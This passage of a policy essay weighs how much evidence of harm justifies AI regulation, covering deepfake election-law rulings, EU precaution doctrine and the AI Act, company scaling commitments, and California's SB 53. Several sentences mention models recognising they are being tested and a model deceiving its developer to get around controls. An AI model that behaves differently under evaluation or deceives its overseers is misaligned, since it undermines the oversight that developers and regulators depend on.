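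Strict scrutiny can raise the evidence threshold, because a court compares a rule with the best alternative, whereas the simple formula compares it with doing nothing. Suppose that a ban costs 1 and would avert 50 of a possible loss of 100, but rebuttals and existing laws would avert 45 at almost no cost. The ban then adds only 5, so the probability of harm needed to justify it rises from 2 to 20 per cent. A state in California's position might therefore gain more from studies showing that rebuttals fail than from further studies showing that deepfakes are dangerous.

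In January 2026 a federal judge held Hawaii's law unconstitutional for similar reasons. The record did not show that legislators had considered any deepfake that had damaged an election, but the judge accepted that the state had a compelling interest, based on expert evidence. Experts on both sides agreed that teaching people to recognise fakes would help. The state's expert objected mainly that teaching would take more resources than a ban, and the judge replied that a state may not restrict speech for the sake of efficiency.

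### The appeal over measured harm

Mendez had struck down AB 2655 earlier in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The ruling was based on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, so it did not depend on whether deepfakes do harm. California appealed that September. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's page lists briefs up to March 2026 but no decision.

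In the appeal, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom (2026), two groups that campaign against restrictions on online speech, filed a brief against the law. They argue that California must show an existing problem instead of a speculative one, and that no evidence suggests deepfakes have meaningfully affected American elections. For the second point, they cite Kapoor and Narayanan's review of 78 cases from the 2024 elections. They also rely on a 2014 appeals court decision that refused to accept "common sense" as proof that false political advertising changes votes.

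This argument puts the whole burden of proof on the state. If courts adopted the groups' standard in full, a state might have to wait until it had measured a change in votes that ordinary polls and election results could not detect. Mendez's approach is more workable because it lets research establish the risk and then requires close scrutiny of the remedy.

The groups' objections to the breadth of AB 2655 are stronger. The law could require a platform to remove a deepfake of a candidate reading words the candidate really wrote, as in the Republican ad about James Talarico. It also applied for four months, which is usually enough time to answer a lie. The case for a restriction is strongest in the last days of a campaign, when the Slovak recording appeared.

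### Laws that survived on procedure

In 2023, Minnesota banned deepfakes meant to influence elections, and the law was still enforceable after two challenges. No court decided in either challenge whether the harm justified the ban.

Kohls and a Republican state legislator, Mary Franson, sued in September 2024. A federal appeals court refused to block the law in February 2026 because Franson had waited 16 months after its passage to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). X brought its own case, and Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reports that the court put X's constitutional claims on hold until the other appeal was over. In December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino turned down X's request for an early ruling, saying the company had not shown that the law could harm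 it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025). Users who spread deepfakes might face charges but the platform would not, according to FindLaw.

The state's evidence came up once, in January 2025, when Provinzino excluded a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford expert on misinformation, about the dangers of deepfakes. She excluded it because it cited articles that an AI tool had invented.

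Delay also counted against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, when it challenged a newer Minnesota law. In May 2026 the state banned "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people, with 197 legislators in favour and one against. This harm is far easier to count than a change in votes, and the state cites an estimate that Grok had generated about 3 million sexualised images. The court declined to suspend the ban, but not because of that number. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, quotes the judge as saying that a company facing irreparable harm would have sued sooner. xAI had sued five days before the law took effect.

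Montana's election law, which bars campaigns from using AI to misrepresent a candidate's position and requires disclaimers on negative AI ads, fared worse. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters blocked officials from enforcing it against Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and a political committee whose advertising he coordinates (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). She found the law likely unconstitutional (MediaPost, 2026, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*), but her order protects only the plaintiffs.

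By the end of 2025 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 28 states with laws on political deepfakes, up from about 20 at the 2024 election. Shapanka writes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there are no federal rules on AI in elections and that the state laws show no consensus.

There is little evidence that these laws change behaviour. Nobody had documented any enforcement in 2024. One of the first signs of an effect comes from Montana, where complaints during the 2026 primary and the state campaign regulator's response gave Bartel good reason to fear prosecution over planned ads. A law that worries one campaign enough to sue probably deters others too. But the Montana case does not show whether the deterred ads would have deceived anyone, and the share of AI ads with disclaimers fell nationally during the 2026 campaign.

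### Precaution in European law

The European Commission's *Communication on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out the European Union's general doctrine for acting on unproven harms. Officials may act when a preliminary scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but the evidence is inconclusive. The measure must be proportionate and consistent with measures in similar cases. Officials must weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and must review the measure as new evidence arrives. The Commission added that a rule can make a company responsible for producing the missing evidence.

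The leading judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. EU governments banned this use in 1998 because they feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, so that related medicines would stop working. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, replied that nobody had proved such a transfer had harmed a patient. The EU's own scientific committee had also seen no immediate risk that justified a ban.

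The court upheld the ban anyway. It held that a government may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk based on unverified conjecture, but need not wait until the danger is fully apparent. The EU could depart from its scientific committee's advice if it gave reasons of similar scientific quality. The EU had evidence for parts of the mechanism, including research on how resistance spreads, and the court considered that enough.

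By this standard, the UK AI Security Institute's tests would probably support some precaution against AI-assisted hacking, because they demonstrate much of the mechanism. A claim that some future model will have hidden goals would be harder to defend without evidence from existing models. The comparison with the American rulings is limited, though, because European courts also protect political speech more strongly than they protect animal feed.

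The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies a similar idea to the most capable general-purpose models. It defines *systemic risk* partly through "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, so it does not require a past disaster. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to produce evidence by evaluating the models and reporting serious incidents. They must also reduce the risks they find and secure the models.

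The European Commission can demand specific safeguards on grounds of danger only after its own evaluation of a model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The model's size alone is not enough. The EU AI Act also lets the Commission restrict or recall a model.

European legislators have not always put the best-documented harms first. The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses borrowers, address discrimination and errors that researchers have already observed. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The main reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, not that anyone had shown the harms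 to be false alarms. The duties on systemic risk, which rest on weaker evidence, had begun about a year before the amendment.

Even a rule that bans nothing can burden people for little benefit if the harm it targets does not exist. The Act requires developers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. In an August 2026 Techdirt post, written after Anthropic had begun to watermark its models' text, Mike Masnick argues that the Act targets a threat that "never really materialized" and mostly burdens people who use the tools properly. His first claim is too broad, since sexual deepfakes and voice-cloning fraud have both occurred. The second is more persuasive, because a propagandist can switch to a model that leaves no mark, while an honest user has little reason to.

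### Company thresholds set in advance

An if-then commitment is meant to establish in advance what evidence would require action. It needs a trigger, a precaution and a way to verify both.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, requires specific precautions when a model reaches a defined trigger. One trigger is the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. The precautions include filters that block such help and stronger security to stop thieves from copying the model. Anthropic tests models before release to check whether they have reached the trigger, and publishes a summary.

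In May 2025 the company applied these precautions to its model Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model met the trigger, but said it could no longer rule this out. Acting on that basis requires much less evidence than waiting for a positive test result, and is sensible when the tests are imprecise and the precaution imposes little burden. It would be harder to justify if the precaution were to abandon the model.

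Anthropic has since acted on a forecast. Its policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the acceleration is observed or expected. On 10 November 2026 the company announced in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier METR had estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

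A trigger based on expectations gives a company time to prepare, which is the main purpose of a warning. But it is harder for outsiders to check than a test score. A company could announce a threshold too early and look responsible, or use a forecast to avoid admitting that its current models had already crossed the threshold. METR's estimate gives outsiders something measured to compare with the company's forecast.

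### Triggers that move, fail or come too late

Companies can rewrite their own triggers and precautions. Anthropic's 2023 policy promised to pause the training of more capable models if the necessary safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 the company dropped that unilateral promise, arguing that it would achieve little by stopping alone while less careful competitors carried on. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both companies have a point about competition, but a promise that lapses when rivals move ahead is weakest when people most need it.

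Developers can also miss a trigger. METR judged that Anthropic's July 2026 models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Treating a failure to rule out danger as a trigger helps when tests are imprecise, but not when a test wrongly gives a clear pass, so outside evaluators need to run their own tests.

The timing problem can be put into numbers. Suppose that a capability becomes dangerous at level D and doubles every τ months, and that a developer needs t months to notice the change and put a precaution in place. The trigger must then be no higher than

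D / 2^(t/τ)

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a company that tests every three months and needs another three to install safeguards should set its trigger at about 41 per cent of the dangerous level. A legislature that starts work only when the trigger goes off, and takes 24 months, would need a trigger at about 3 per cent. A trigger that low would lose support because it would go off for models that are nowhere near dangerous. This supports Transformer's case for passing a framework law early.

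Transformer also distinguishes three ways to enforce if-then commitments. Companies can make them voluntarily, governments can require companies to write and follow their own, or governments can write the commitments themselves. The newsletter favours the second. It argues that companies under competitive pressure are unlikely to keep voluntary promises, citing reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI, and that nobody yet knows enough about dangerous capabilities to set specific triggers in law.

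### Frontier AI laws in California and New York

California chose this middle course after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 by experts he had appointed, counts more than observed harm as evidence. It also accepts modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and tests in which researchers try to make a system misbehave. It cites nuclear weapons, whose destructiveness people could predict without seeing one explode. Predicting harm from AI is harder, since physicists understood how a bomb works far better than anyone understands how an AI might escape control, but the example does show that a prediction can be evidence.

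SB 53, signed that September, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it imposes the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state does not have to show that any particular model poses such a risk before the duties apply.

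Most of those duties produce evidence. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Some reportable incidents involve no injury, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The law also protects employees who disclose serious dangers.

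SB 53 restricts developers mainly by holding them to the frameworks they publish. A large developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It may still change the framework, even to weaken a trigger, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and made the law similar to California's SB 53. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Legislators in both states dropped the provision that required a judgement about how dangerous a model is, but kept those that would help someone make that judgement.

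Duties to produce evidence can still be challenged under the First Amendment. Mendez's ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta* quotes a 2024 appeals court decision under which even a pure "transparency" measure faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech. A developer might argue that a duty to publish its views on catastrophic risk does exactly that. California has so far had some success defending a different disclosure law, which requires AI companies to reveal what is in their training data. A district court refused xAI's request to suspend it, and the state has urged the appeals court to agree because the law serves an "important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. An important interest is easier to prove than the compelling one that strict scrutiny requires, so whether a safety report counts as commercial speech could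 decide how much evidence of danger a state needs before it can require developers to produce more.

### Federal access and export controls

The federal government took stronger action in 2026 with less public explanation. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Early access is a process rule because it lets officials test a model before the public can use it.

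On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Developers are unlikely to treat the framework as optional after seeing a competitor lose its best products for 19 days.

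A brief withdrawal can be reasonable on fairly weak evidence, because most of its drawbacks end when the model returns. But outsiders cannot judge whether this one was reasonable. In November, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose how the framework works. By contrast, the EU had to give scientific reasons for banning virginiamycin, and Pfizer could dispute them in court, although it lost.
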